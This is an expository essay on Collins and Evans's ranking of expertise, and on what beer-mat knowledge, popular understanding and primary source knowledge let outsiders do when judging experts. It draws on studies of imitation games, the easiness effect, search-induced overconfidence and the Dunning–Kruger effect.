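# Beer-mat knowledge, popular understanding and primary source knowledge as bases for judging experts

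## The Collins–Evans ranking of expertise

People who cannot do a field's work often have to decide which of its experts to believe. A juror hears two toxicologists contradict each other, or a minister must approve a drug while scientists are still arguing about it. The Parliament of Australia's guide for legislators, *Expertise and public policy*, divides the problem into finding the relevant experts and then choosing between their claims. Many people also hear from experts only through journalists or lobby groups, who may understand the subject poorly themselves.

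Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, classified knowledge in what they call the Periodic Table of Expertises. One row ranks what a person can know of a specialist field, from a stray fact up to the ability to do the field's work. Another row lists the ways in which people judge experts.

### Where the ranking comes from

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) wrote that in the 1950s and 1960s social scientists and the public treated scientific training as a licence to speak with authority, often well outside the scientist's own field. From the early 1970s, sociologists weakened the grounds for this deference by showing that scientists settle their disputes partly by ordinary social means. This made it easier to argue that other people should have a say in technical decisions, but it gave no reason to limit who those people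 should be. Collins and Evans named this the "Problem of Extension". They proposed setting the limit by expertise rather than truth, because politicians usually have to decide before scientists agree on what is true. They treated expertise as something real that a person has or lacks, regardless of formal qualifications.

Collins and Evans's standard case is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. The sociologist Brian Wynne had found that the farmers knew a great deal about hill sheep and how rainwater behaves on the fells, but that government scientists were reluctant to learn from them. Collins and Evans counted the farmers as experts without certificates. By the same reasoning, they counted scientists who speak outside their specialism as members of the general public.

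That first paper distinguished only three levels: no expertise, enough to hold an interesting conversation with specialists, and enough to contribute to their work. Five years later, Collins and Evans added the lower levels and published the full table in *Rethinking Expertise*.

### The five kinds and the line between them

Beer-mat knowledge ranks lowest. It is an isolated fact or formula that its holder can repeat but not use. Popular understanding is the next level, a grasp of a field's ideas from journalism and popular books. Primary source knowledge ranks third and comes from reading the field's research papers. Interactional expertise ranks fourth and is command of the specialists' spoken language without the ability to do their work. Contributory expertise, the highest level, is the ability to do the work and add to it.

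The important division is between the third and fourth kinds of knowledge, and it depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. Everyone has a good deal of it. Native speakers use their language fluently without being able to state its grammar, and they know roughly how to interpret a newspaper report without having studied this. The first three kinds require only this common tacit knowledge, literacy and a general education. The top two also require the specialists' own tacit knowledge. Collins and his Cardiff colleague Martin Weinel, in *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), knew of only one way to acquire that, "some form of sustained social contact with the group that has it". This contact is usually called immersion.

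The steps in the ranking are less even than they look. Reading more and better material takes someone from beer-mat knowledge through popular understanding to primary source knowledge, but no further. Moving beyond that requires spending time among the specialists, and few outsiders get the chance.

The ranking rests on an unusual definition of an expert. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) defines an expert as someone whom a specialist group has socialised, whether or not that person is right. This allows two experts to disagree fiercely without either being less of an expert, but it limits what the ranking can offer a juror. The ranking can help to show who is in a position to hold a technical opinion, but not whose opinion is correct or which fields deserve a hearing. Astrologers have a difficult skill that outsiders could not easily fake, and Collins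 and Evans admitted in 2002 that they had almost nothing to say about why astronomy counts and astrology does not, beyond pointing to the way of life of Western science.

### Interactional expertise and the gravitational-wave tests

Collins and Evans regard interactional expertise as their discovery, and their main example of it is Collins himself. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space-time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops and spent more time with the physicists than with other sociologists. He could not do a calculation in the field or help to build a detector, but he found that he could discuss physics competently with the physicists over lunch.

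*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how Collins and his colleagues tested this. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to a fellow physicist in the field and to Collins. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the paired answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they could not tell which set was his, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

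The test's conditions helped Collins, because the organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones (such as who supervised a participant's doctorate) and edited out obvious signs of style, as Collins and Evans (2015) acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I*. A reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objected that a mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist at once. Collins and Evans had defended the ban because physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who replied that mathematics was central to his work. Given that objection, the test can establish only that Collins had learned the physicists' talk well enough to answer as they would, which is a real achievement but a narrower one than fully understanding their physics.

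In 2015 Collins ran a more elaborate version, partly to find out how far his knowledge had faded since he stopped attending regularly. Bangalore Sathyprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored the 72 answers in random order, from one point ("does not know") to four ("knows gravitational-wave physics"), for a maximum total of 32 per person.

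| Who answered | Marks from 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

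The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers. The astronomers' result is more relevant to the lower ranks of knowledge. They worked down the corridor from gravitational-wave physicists, and the best of them reported relying on seminars, papers read for review committees and articles at the level of *Scientific American*. The astronomers still averaged about 2.4 points an answer, not far above "unconvincing". A physics career with some specialist reading and listening did not bring them near Collins, a sociologist who had spent ten years among the specialists.

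The third column of marks shows the problem from the juror's side. The two social scientists with no special link to the subject gave every group between 17 and 20. Even with the answers in front of them, they could not tell who knew the subject and who did not. Collins concludes that the public is easy to fool because all experts look the same to it. Two markers are weak evidence for a claim about the public, and Collins designed the test, took part as a contestant and marked answers. The pattern across the columns does at least fit his theory's prediction that markers who know less are less able to discriminate.

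Collins later asked a specialist in theoretical optics and a particle physicist to mark the same answers. They came from a university where gravitational waves were not a main concern, and their marks differed. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19. The first marker may have caught something that the specialists missed, or may have reacted to style, as Collins suspects. Either way, the result is weak evidence against the *Physics World* reviewer's other claim, that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than an immersed sociologist. It is weak because marking short verbal answers is very different from checking a paper's data and calculations.

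Expertise gained through immersion also fades. Collins was once sure that the physicists were wrong about the cause of gravity gradients, small changes in gravitational pull that disturb a detector's mirrors. He thought they came mainly from wind and changing air density, which had been the accepted view a decade earlier. The specialists had since decided that seismic ripples in the ground mattered far more, and Collins had missed the change. He thinks he would not have made the mistake if he had kept up the fuller contact of earlier years.

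### Judging the claim and judging the person

Collins and Evans call the ability to judge experts or their claims meta-expertise. It covers two tasks that are easily confused. A person can judge a claim by its content, following the evidence and reasoning to see whether they hold up, or judge the expert who makes it, by asking whether the expert is honest, who pays them and what their colleagues think of them. The markers in the 2015 test could judge only the content, because they did not know whose answers they were reading.

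Two of the table's meta-expertises concern people. One is ubiquitous discrimination, the everyday social sense that everyone uses to judge salespeople and politicians. Collins and Evans illustrated it in 2002 with cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature in simple laboratory apparatus. Most reasonably literate people "know" that scientists tried it and found it wanting. They have never examined the experiments, but they have learned from the news that mainstream scientists have made up their minds. They rightly give this more weight than the excellent credentials of Martin Fleischmann, the field's co-founder, who went on believing in it.

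Local discrimination works in the same way but uses better information, gained from dealing with particular people or institutions. People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant needed no radiochemistry to distrust its reassurances about contamination, because its managers had been less than open with them before. Collins and Evans call such judgements transmuted, since the judge turns a social conclusion (these people are not candid) into a technical one (the land may not be safe). By 2016 they had become warier of the everyday version, ubiquitous discrimination, and described it as too unreliable to count as a contribution to a technical debate. They still valued local knowledge, above all when it exposes corrupt or careless work.

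The other three meta-expertises require some grasp of the subject. Technical connoisseurship is the skill of a critic or an experienced customer, such as an architect who can tell good tiling from bad without ever having laid a tile. Downward discrimination is the ability of people who know something of a subject to spot those who know less. Collins, Evans and Weinel give the example of a protester who thought that genetically modified crops must be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive markers. Spotting this error takes very little knowledge of science. Downward discrimination works in only one direction, so someone whose knowledge comes from magazines cannot use it to judge a specialist.

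Referred expertise is experience in one specialism applied to another. The managers of large physics projects often cannot do the work they direct, but most have done comparable work elsewhere and know what it involves. Collins and Evans later divided the idea in two. A manager who brings technical methods into a new field must first acquire interactional expertise there. A manager who knows how scientists behave, for instance that supporters of one approach tend to insist their rivals' ideas will never work, can use that knowledge without learning the new field's content.

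Some checks fall between the two tasks. Anyone can notice that a claim contradicts itself, conflicts with what the same expert said last year, or suits the speaker's interests. These checks concern the claim itself but require hardly any scientific knowledge.

The table ends with three outward signs of expertise, and a reader's summary of the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, notes the weakness of each. Credentials leave out people like the Cumbrian farmers, who had none. A track record leaves out anyone new to public debate and helps little in a new field. Collins and Evans prefer experience, although it doesn't guarantee expertise. As they remark in the 2002 paper, a person can have huge experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it.

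### When several specialties compete

A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) accepted that the scheme makes sense when one specialty plainly covers the problem, but argued that it applies much less well when several specialties have competing claims to it. The reviewer's example was Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that was the subject of thousands of lawsuits over possible birth defects. Judges had to decide whether to admit evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of earlier studies). One of the cases led to the US Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. A judge might be satisfied that every witness had contributory expertise in some field and still not know which fields mattered.

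In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) reply to other critics but address the same gap. They distinguish the political choice of a question from the technical choice of which specialties can answer it. Government scientists had in effect asked about the half-lives of radioactive isotopes and their interaction with soil, which left the farmers out. If they had asked about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, the farmers would have counted as relevant experts. Collins, Evans and Weinel do not trust politicians or the public to make the technical choice, and the farmers' treatment shows that specialists get it wrong too. They would give it to a mixed panel of contributory experts and social scientists who understand how expertise works, a group they nickname "The Owls".

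The reply is only partly satisfying, because whoever appoints the contributory experts must already have a fair idea of which fields are relevant, which was the reviewer's question. A panel also suits a government with months to spare better than a judge in the middle of a trial. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) later proposes relying on "ambassadors", one or two members of a specialty who immerse themselves in another group's talk until they can represent its thinking at home. Ambassadors could have helped the epidemiologists and the chemists in the Bendectin cases to understand each other, but the judge would still have had to take the ambassadors' word for it.

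## Beer-mat knowledge: facts without use

Collins and Evans named the lowest kind of knowledge after a beer mat that briefly explained holograms. According to the mat, a hologram is a sort of three-dimensional photograph that needs laser light. A drinker who reads this can repeat it, but is no nearer to making a hologram. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* also gives the example of chess, where knowing that the bishop moves diagonally does not make someone a chess player.

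### What the holder can and cannot do

The drinker can now answer a quiz question about holograms, and perhaps win a wedge at Trivial Pursuit, which is the example in the Parliament of Australia's guide. The guide quotes Collins and Evans as saying that, beyond this, such a fact "does not enable one to do anything much".

Making a hologram takes much more knowledge. According to notes on holography from the University of Toronto, the experimenter splits a beam of light, sends the two parts along different paths and recombines them on a screen, where they form an interference pattern (bright and dark areas where the light waves reinforce or cancel each other). An object in one of the paths disturbs the pattern, and a photographic plate in place of the screen records the disturbance. Even these notes would not be enough for most people, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge.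 Western physicists did not manage to repeat Russian scientists' measurements on sapphire until 1999, 20 years after the originals. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributed at least some of the delay to know-how that had not reached the West.

The drinker cannot correct a mistake either. If the printer had put "ordinary light" instead of "laser light", the drinker would repeat that just as confidently. The fact also doesn't help with a new case. If someone breaks a holographic plate made by the Toronto method in two, each piece shows the whole object, though from a narrower range of angles, because light from every part of the object reached every part of the plate. A person who thinks of the plate as a photograph will expect each piece to show half of the object.

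Learning more facts of the same sort does not necessarily help. In 1946 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a chess player who memorises every rule and maxim that a clever opponent can think of, recites them perfectly, and still plays badly. Weinel (2010), in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, cites a more everyday case, British employers' complaint that school-leavers learn facts for highly standardised exams and cannot apply them anywhere else. He takes this from press reports, so it is an illustration rather than evidence. Weinel still considers facts important, since experts know a great many of them, but he argues that experts can use their facts because they also have tacit knowledge.

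### The inference test

Popular understanding is the next level up from beer-mat knowledge, and differs from it in that the holder can draw further correct inferences. In Collins and Evans's example, which the Australian guide repeats, someone who knows that antibiotics do not cure viral diseases, and that influenza is a viral disease, can work out that antibiotics will not cure influenza. A person with only beer-mat knowledge knows the first statement as a formula and draws no inference from it.

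The test works only if the case is new to the person, because people can also memorise conclusions, such as "No antibiotics for flu", which would fit on a beer mat. A better question is whether antibiotics could help a flu patient who has developed bacterial pneumonia. Someone repeating the slogan will say no, but someone who understands that antibiotics act on bacteria will say that they may help with the pneumonia, though not with the flu.

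The test also shows that whether something is beer-mat knowledge depends as much on the person as on the fact. Someone who learns that bishops move diagonally may only be able to repeat it, or may realise that a bishop starting on a light square can never reach a dark one. Most adults can draw some small inference like this from most facts they learn, so beer-mat knowledge is probably rarer than the name suggests. It is most likely in subjects where the words mean little to the person repeating them.

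### What a right answer is worth

A person who has to judge an expert can still ask the expert about such facts. Right answers are less informative than errors, and a single error can reveal a lot, as it did with the protester who thought that genetically modified crops must be radioactive.

Suppose a real expert answers 99% of factual questions about the field correctly, and a well-read impostor 90%. The expert is then only 1.1 times as likely as the impostor to answer a question correctly (99% against 90%), but the impostor is ten times as likely to answer it wrongly (10% against 1%). If the answers are independent, the ratios multiply, so ten right answers favour the expert by about 2.6 to 1 (1.1 to the power of ten).

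| Result | Chance if a real expert answers | Chance if the impostor answers | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, right | 99% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 for the expert |
| Ten questions, all right | 90% | 35% | 2.6 to 1 for the expert |
| One question, wrong | 1% | 10% | 10 to 1 for the impostor |
| Ten questions, one wrong | 9% | 39% | 4.2 to 1 for the impostor |

It takes about 24 right answers to cancel one wrong one. Factual questions are therefore better for exposing impostors than for identifying experts.

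What the questioner should conclude from the odds depends on how common impostors are. If half of the people who claim to be experts are genuine, ten right answers raise the chance that this one is genuine from 50% to 72%. On an internet forum where only one claimant in five is genuine, ten right answers raise it to 39%. In a hospital, where perhaps 19 in 20 are genuine, a person who says they are a doctor and gets one question wrong is still a real doctor about two times in three, so it is sensible to ask more questions.

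The imbalance between right and wrong answers arises because the questions are easy and the impostor gets most of them right. With harder questions, which the expert gets right 80% of the time and the impostor 20%, a single right answer would favour the expert by 4 to 1. But the questioner has to know the answers to mark them, and an outsider mostly knows the easy ones. Likewise, the mathematical problem that Physics World's reviewer wanted to set Collins would probably have been a better test than any quiz, but a juror couldn't have marked it.

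### When the questioner has the wrong answer

The calculation assumes that the questioner's own fact is correct and up to date. Collins was wrong about gravity gradients because he held on to a view that the specialists had dropped. A questioner who had learned the subject from a ten-year-old book would have marked him right and every current specialist wrong. The same problem arises when the fact was never true. A questioner who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will fail every competent neuroscientist on that question.

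Simplified facts cause more trouble than false ones because they are common and partly true. Arizona State University's *Holograms*, a page for general readers, introduces a hologram as "essentially" a three-dimensional photograph and then explains how differently the two are made. An expert who hears the short version as a quiz question may well object that the plate records an interference pattern, not a picture. In another constructed example, experts correct the question in this way 40% of the time, impostors fail to give the expected answer 10% of the time, and the questioner counts both as errors. Experts then make "errors" four times as often as impostors, so an "error" is evidence of expertise, and a questioner who treats it as a sign of fraud is mistaken.

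An impostor can also say that the matter is more complicated than that, so hearing an objection proves little. It helps to ask the person to explain the objection and then to check the explanation in a textbook, since an impostor who has to give details risks making a mistake.

An impostor may also prepare. *Mastermind and Expert Mind* (Foster, Friedlander and Fine, 2025) studied elite quizzers, who train for general-knowledge competitions and acquire "prodigious knowledge". Someone with that sort of memory and a month's notice could match the expert's 99%, and a right answer would then not help to tell them apart. The answers would also no longer be independent, because someone who has memorised a textbook will get ten questions from it right as easily as one. Ten right answers would then be hardly better evidence than one. Questions that call for a fresh inference are harder to prepare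 for, although here too the questioner must know what a good inference in the field looks like.

Some people give convincing answers because they have learned from long contact with a group, not because they have memorised facts. Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions* mentions a Danish colleague of Collins who was exploring whether childless midwives could answer questions about childbirth well enough to convince women who had given birth. It also reports that colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among the normally sighted, seem better at passing for them than the other way round. Knowledge gained this way is much closer to interactional expertise than to quiz knowledge. An outsider who only checks whether answers are right cannot tell a midwife from a quizzer who has read up on childbirth.

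### Two experts who know the same facts

Outsiders often face two genuine experts who disagree, so spotting an impostor would not help them. They cannot solve this by becoming experts themselves, because people lack the time, and often the capacity, to acquire expertise in more than a very few subjects (Levy 2024, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*).

There is a simple argument that beer-mat facts are useless for choosing between two experts. A factual question separates two people only if they are likely to answer it differently. Both experts will know any fact well known enough to have reached the outsider, so each will get it right 99% of the time and the odds between them stay at 1 to 1. Even a wrong answer means little, because either expert might have slipped. The experts do give different answers about the facts in dispute, but the outsider doesn't know which answer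 is correct. For example, two toxicologists may agree on the concentration of a drug in a dead man's blood and disagree about whether it killed him. A juror who has memorised the textbook definition of a lethal dose can't use it to choose between them, because both accept it.

The argument is sound for quiz questions, but it overlooks that a fact can also be used to check whether an expert's conclusion follows. Base rates, or how often something happens anyway, are the best example. Suppose, in another invented case, that 20,000 women took a drug for morning sickness, and an expert for the families tells the jury that 500 of them had babies with birth defects. A juror who knows that about three babies in a hundred have a birth defect regardless of the drug will expect about 600 cases among 20,000 births. The 500 cases are therefore no evidence against the drug, and the juror has found a flaw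 in the expert's reasoning without knowing any toxicology.

The objection shows that a single fact can help someone choose between experts. But the juror needed more than beer-mat knowledge in Collins and Evans's sense, because using the fact meant multiplying the rate by the number of births and seeing what the result meant for the claim. By the inference test, that is popular understanding. A juror who could only recite "three in a hundred" would have been as impressed by the 500 cases as everyone else.

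Comparing the number of cases with the base rate can also mislead. The drug could cause one rare defect without noticeably changing the total, or the 500 might include only the cases that families reported. Choosing the right base rate (all defects or one type, all mothers or mothers of the same age) requires some knowledge of the field. In a trial, each side's lawyers will usually choose the figure that suits their case.

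Some useful facts are about the field rather than its subject matter. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, a chapter that draws on cognitive psychology, treats expertise as learning which cues go with which outcomes. It distinguishes objective feedback, such as winning or losing a chess match, from subjective feedback. An outsider can often find out which kind a field provides without understanding its content. If one expert has spent twenty years making predictions that events soon proved right or wrong, and the other has mostly had colleagues' opinions as feedback, the outsider has some reason to put more weight on the first one's experience. This doesn't help the juror with two toxicologists, because they belong to the same field and learned from the same kind of feedback.

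## Popular understanding and the confidence it gives

The juror who used the normal rate of birth defects to check an expert's conclusion was relying on popular understanding. People who get this understanding from journalism and popular books can explain a field's ideas to a friend and draw simple conclusions from them.

According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, popular understanding is "only appropriate to settled science". This severely limits its use for judging experts, because experts who disagree in public are often disagreeing about unsettled questions. Popular accounts also seem to make readers more confident in their own judgement. Psychologists have tried to measure this in several ways, and some of their results are much stronger than others.

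### Settled and disputed science

Specialists give much the same answer to a settled question, so a popular author can leave out how they reached it without doing much harm. A reader who learns that the continents move does not need to know how geologists worked this out from the magnetism of sea-floor rocks, because nobody who knows the method doubts the result.

Popular accounts of a disputed question often leave out what the specialists are arguing about. Collins's main example comes from the early years of gravitational-wave physics, the field he studied. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that his detectors, large aluminium bars, had picked up gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and by the mid-1970s nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that the experiments alone could not have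 settled the matter. A good detector is one that picks up the waves if they are there, but the physicists did not know whether waves of the necessary strength were there, and they could find out only with a good detector. When a rival group found nothing, either Weber was wrong or the rival's detector was poor. The physicists told Collins that, in deciding whose work to trust, they relied partly on an experimenter's reputation, the prestige of the university and information that never reached print.

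Someone following the story in the newspapers would have read that Weber had found gravitational waves and, some years later, that others had not. Without knowing the doubts about each detector or the standing of each group, they could do little more than count the groups on each side.

Collins used the poet Thomas Campbell's phrase "distance lends enchantment" to mean that a finding looks more certain the further someone is from the laboratory that produced it. The people who did the experiment remember the failed runs and the data they discarded. Colleagues elsewhere read a paper that mentions few of these, and the public reads a sentence or two about the result. The finding can come to look more certain without anyone exaggerating, because each retelling drops some reasons for doubt and keeps the conclusion.

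Distance from a field seems to make people more certain of its claims only if they trust the source. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, argued that the engineers who built the systems were less certain of them than the officials who ran the programmes, but that outsiders committed to rival weapons were less certain still. Journalists can also make a matter look less settled than it is by giving a few dissenters as much space as the mainstream.

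During the Covid-19 pandemic, the public saw science that was still unsettled. Sauerland (2024) recalls in *How to Communicate Science* that laypeople often struggled to understand why recommendations changed quickly and why experts did not always agree. Given Collins's saying, one would expect this of people who had mostly encountered science as finished results, although confusing official advice may also have contributed.

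The limit to settled science is also hard to apply, because a popular account of a disputed finding can read just like an account of an established one. To stay within the limit, a reader has to know which questions are settled. That depends on what specialists think of one another's work, which the account may leave out.

### The easiness effect

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes a 2012 experiment in which people without medical training read short arguments about the causes of medical problems. One version of each argument was full of technical terms, and the other replaced them with everyday words. The researchers made up the claims to minimise the influence of earlier knowledge and beliefs. After the easy version, readers agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgement of it,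 and felt less need to consult an expert. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

The effect also appears with real journalism. Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017), in *When science becomes too easy*, compared articles for the general public with articles for experts. Readers of the popular articles were again more inclined to trust their own judgement. They were also less likely to say that they needed an expert, although The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that they told the researchers they were not certain. The team suggested that simplified accounts may leave readers with the impression of "a fairly complete picture of the issue at hand" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*).

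The 2021 experiment tested whether the effect holds for subjects on which readers already have an opinion. Its 43 participants were German undergraduates who strongly believed that humans are causing climate change and did not study a related science. Each student read four texts of about 240 words each. Two attributed climate change to a human cause (methane emissions or the clearing of forests), and two to a natural one (changes in the sun's activity or in the Earth's orbit). One text in each pair was easy and the other technical. The students then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

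| Average rating after reading | Easy texts | Technical texts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Confidence in judging the claim from present knowledge | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Wish to find an expert and rely on that person's judgement | 4.28 | 4.63 |

These shifts are modest. Even after the easy texts, the students rated their wish for an expert just above the middle of the scale and their confidence in their own judgement just below it. The differences came from the texts that fitted what the students already believed. When a text gave the sun or the Earth's orbit as the cause, simple wording made no significant difference to any of the four ratings.

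Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler conclude that a clash with existing beliefs reminds readers of their limits, much as difficult language does. But the claims that contradicted the students' beliefs were also false, so the students may have resisted those texts because they knew enough about climate change to see that the claims were wrong. The experiment excluded people who believed that the sun was responsible for climate change, and they might well have found the simple text about the sun persuasive.

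The students also wrote to a fictitious friend to explain their judgements. About a third of them mentioned how hard or easy the text was to understand after reading a technical one, but only a few did after an easy one. Readers apparently seldom notice that simple language persuades them, though they do notice when difficult language puts them off.

Someone who can follow an argument has more reason to accept it than someone who can't, which may justify some of the extra agreement among readers of the easy version. But it does not justify their feeling less need for an expert, because the easy and technical versions made the same case and left out the same rival explanations and contrary evidence. Readers of the easy version understood the argument better but knew no more about what was missing.

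The effect shrank but did not disappear when the researchers warned readers that a claim was controversial (in 2013) or that its subject was very complex (in 2014). In a 2019 experiment it occurred even when the text came from an obviously unreliable source. Other researchers have found it with other topics, and a team led by the media psychologist Kai Kaspar found it with animated video summaries of studies. The University of Cologne, where Kaspar works, reports that viewers of the simpler videos understood the research better, found the videos more credible and trusted their own evaluation more.

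### Searching the internet

People who look things up online also tend to rate their own knowledge more highly afterwards. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) tested this in nine experiments in *Searching for Explanations*. Typically, one group searched the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while another group considered the same questions without using the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. The searchers rated themselves higher, although their searches had not covered those subjects. In one version, they also chose pictures of more active brains to represent their own.

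Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Fisher writes that people may have a rude awakening when they lose that access, for example on a flight without Wi-Fi, and find they don't know what they thought they knew.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023) later replicated the effect in four experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. Some participants searched for explanations and others only read the same explanations. The searchers rated their ability to explain higher, so reading alone does not account for the increase. The pictures on the web pages did not account for it either. In the last experiment, participants who did no searching but saw a list of results with short previews before reading were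 as confident as the searchers. The previews probably made the explanations seem familiar. If so, the internet is not essential to the effect, and someone who skims a magazine's summary before reading the article may feel the same unearned confidence.

People can also become more confident in their own understanding by hearing that experts understand something, without reading any explanation. In 2016 the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to participants and told some of them that scientists fully understood the phenomenon. Those participants rated their own understanding higher than people who were told that scientists had not yet explained it. Readers of popular articles often learn only that scientists understand something, so this is another way that distance from the research can make science look clearer than it is.

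The internet experiments are only indirect evidence of how searching affects people's judgement of experts, because no participant had to judge one. The easiness experiments are more relevant, because the researchers asked readers directly whether they wanted an expert's help.

### Overconfidence and attitudes to science

*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Nicholas Light, Philip Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports five survey studies that compared what people know about science, what they think they know and whether they accept what scientists say. The studies covered seven issues on which scientists largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, as well as attitudes to Covid-19 measures. The people most opposed to the scientific consensus scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge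 and rated their own understanding highest.

In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023), Lackner and colleagues measured overconfidence without self-ratings. Using four large surveys from Europe and the United States that spanned 30 years, they treated a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence if the person could have chosen "don't know". Overconfidence was greatest among people with middling knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science.

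An earlier version by Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, shows how the measure works. It drew on 84,469 interviews in 34 European countries between 1989 and 2005, with up to 13 true-or-false statements each. Let *k* be the share of questions a person answers correctly. People who knew exactly what they knew would say "don't know" to the rest and never give a wrong answer. In practice, confidence rose faster than knowledge, roughly along the curve −*k*² + 2*k* + 0.1. If confidence is the share of questions people chose to answer, subtracting *k* gives the share they got wrong, *k* − *k*² + 0.1. This is 19% for people who got a tenth of the questions right and 35% for people who got half right. The curve gives impossible values for the highest scorers, but the share of wrong answers must fall near the top, because people who get nearly everything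 right have few questions left to get wrong.

According to Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, the people most likely to engage with popular science know a fair amount about science and are also the most overconfident. If that is right, popular understanding is the most dangerous level of knowledge.

However, the measure has a problem, because people who guess on a true-or-false test get half their guesses right on average. The invented results below are for a 12-question test and assume that the guessers have average luck.

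| Person | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and admits it | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Knows nothing and guesses throughout | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knows six answers and admits not knowing the rest | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Knows eight answers and guesses the rest | 10 | 2 | 0 |

A person who knows nothing and guesses gets a middling score and the most wrong answers, so this measure gives them the same "intermediate knowledge" as someone who knows half the answers. Lackner and colleagues could fairly reply that willingness to guess is what they mean by overconfidence. But then the peak may consist partly of bold guessers who know little, and it would not show that moderate knowledge makes people overconfident. The survey answers don't show how many people guessed. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, a study of autism knowledge tests, also points out that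 people with partial knowledge may choose "don't know", which hides what they do know.

The team cautions that the study does not imply causality, according to LIP, the Portuguese physics institute where some of them work. They also caution that the measure might not generalise beyond scientific knowledge or to surveys that penalise wrong answers heavily. The Nautilus article's inference about readers of popular science goes further than this evidence allows.

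### The statistical objection

Many studies of overconfidence follow the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who reported in 1999 that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most. These studies usually subtract people's test scores from their ratings of themselves. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, explain why this method almost guarantees the same pattern. Even if nobody had any insight into their own ability and everyone rated themselves 3 or 4 out of 5, the weakest people would overestimate themselves a great deal and the strongest would slightly underestimate themselves.

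McIntosh and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter scored about 35% and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtracting the scores from these ratings gives an overestimate of 35 points for the bottom quarter and 15 for the top. But the visitors also rated how certain they were of each answer, and the poorest scorers were much less certain than the best.

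The same problem affects *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), which tested people who had watched explainer videos and divided them into quarters by knowledge score. It found that people in the lower quarters overestimated their understanding, and that in the lower half there was no significant correlation between knowledge and belief in one's own understanding. This may mean that people with little knowledge cannot tell how little they have, but the same results would appear if most people gave themselves similar ratings regardless of what they knew.

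Some researchers still find a real Dunning-Kruger effect. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used 18 ability tests that members of a British birth cohort took at the ages of 5, 10 and 16. People of lower ability judged themselves less accurately, though the pattern came from men overestimating themselves and women underestimating themselves. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, reproduced the usual pattern and separated its causes, finding that test performance accounted for nearly all of it and people's insight into their own ability for almost none. In their 2026 paper, McIntosh and colleagues accept that some analyses find poor performers misjudging themselves, but consider the bias too small and limited to too few people to explain large-scale behaviour.

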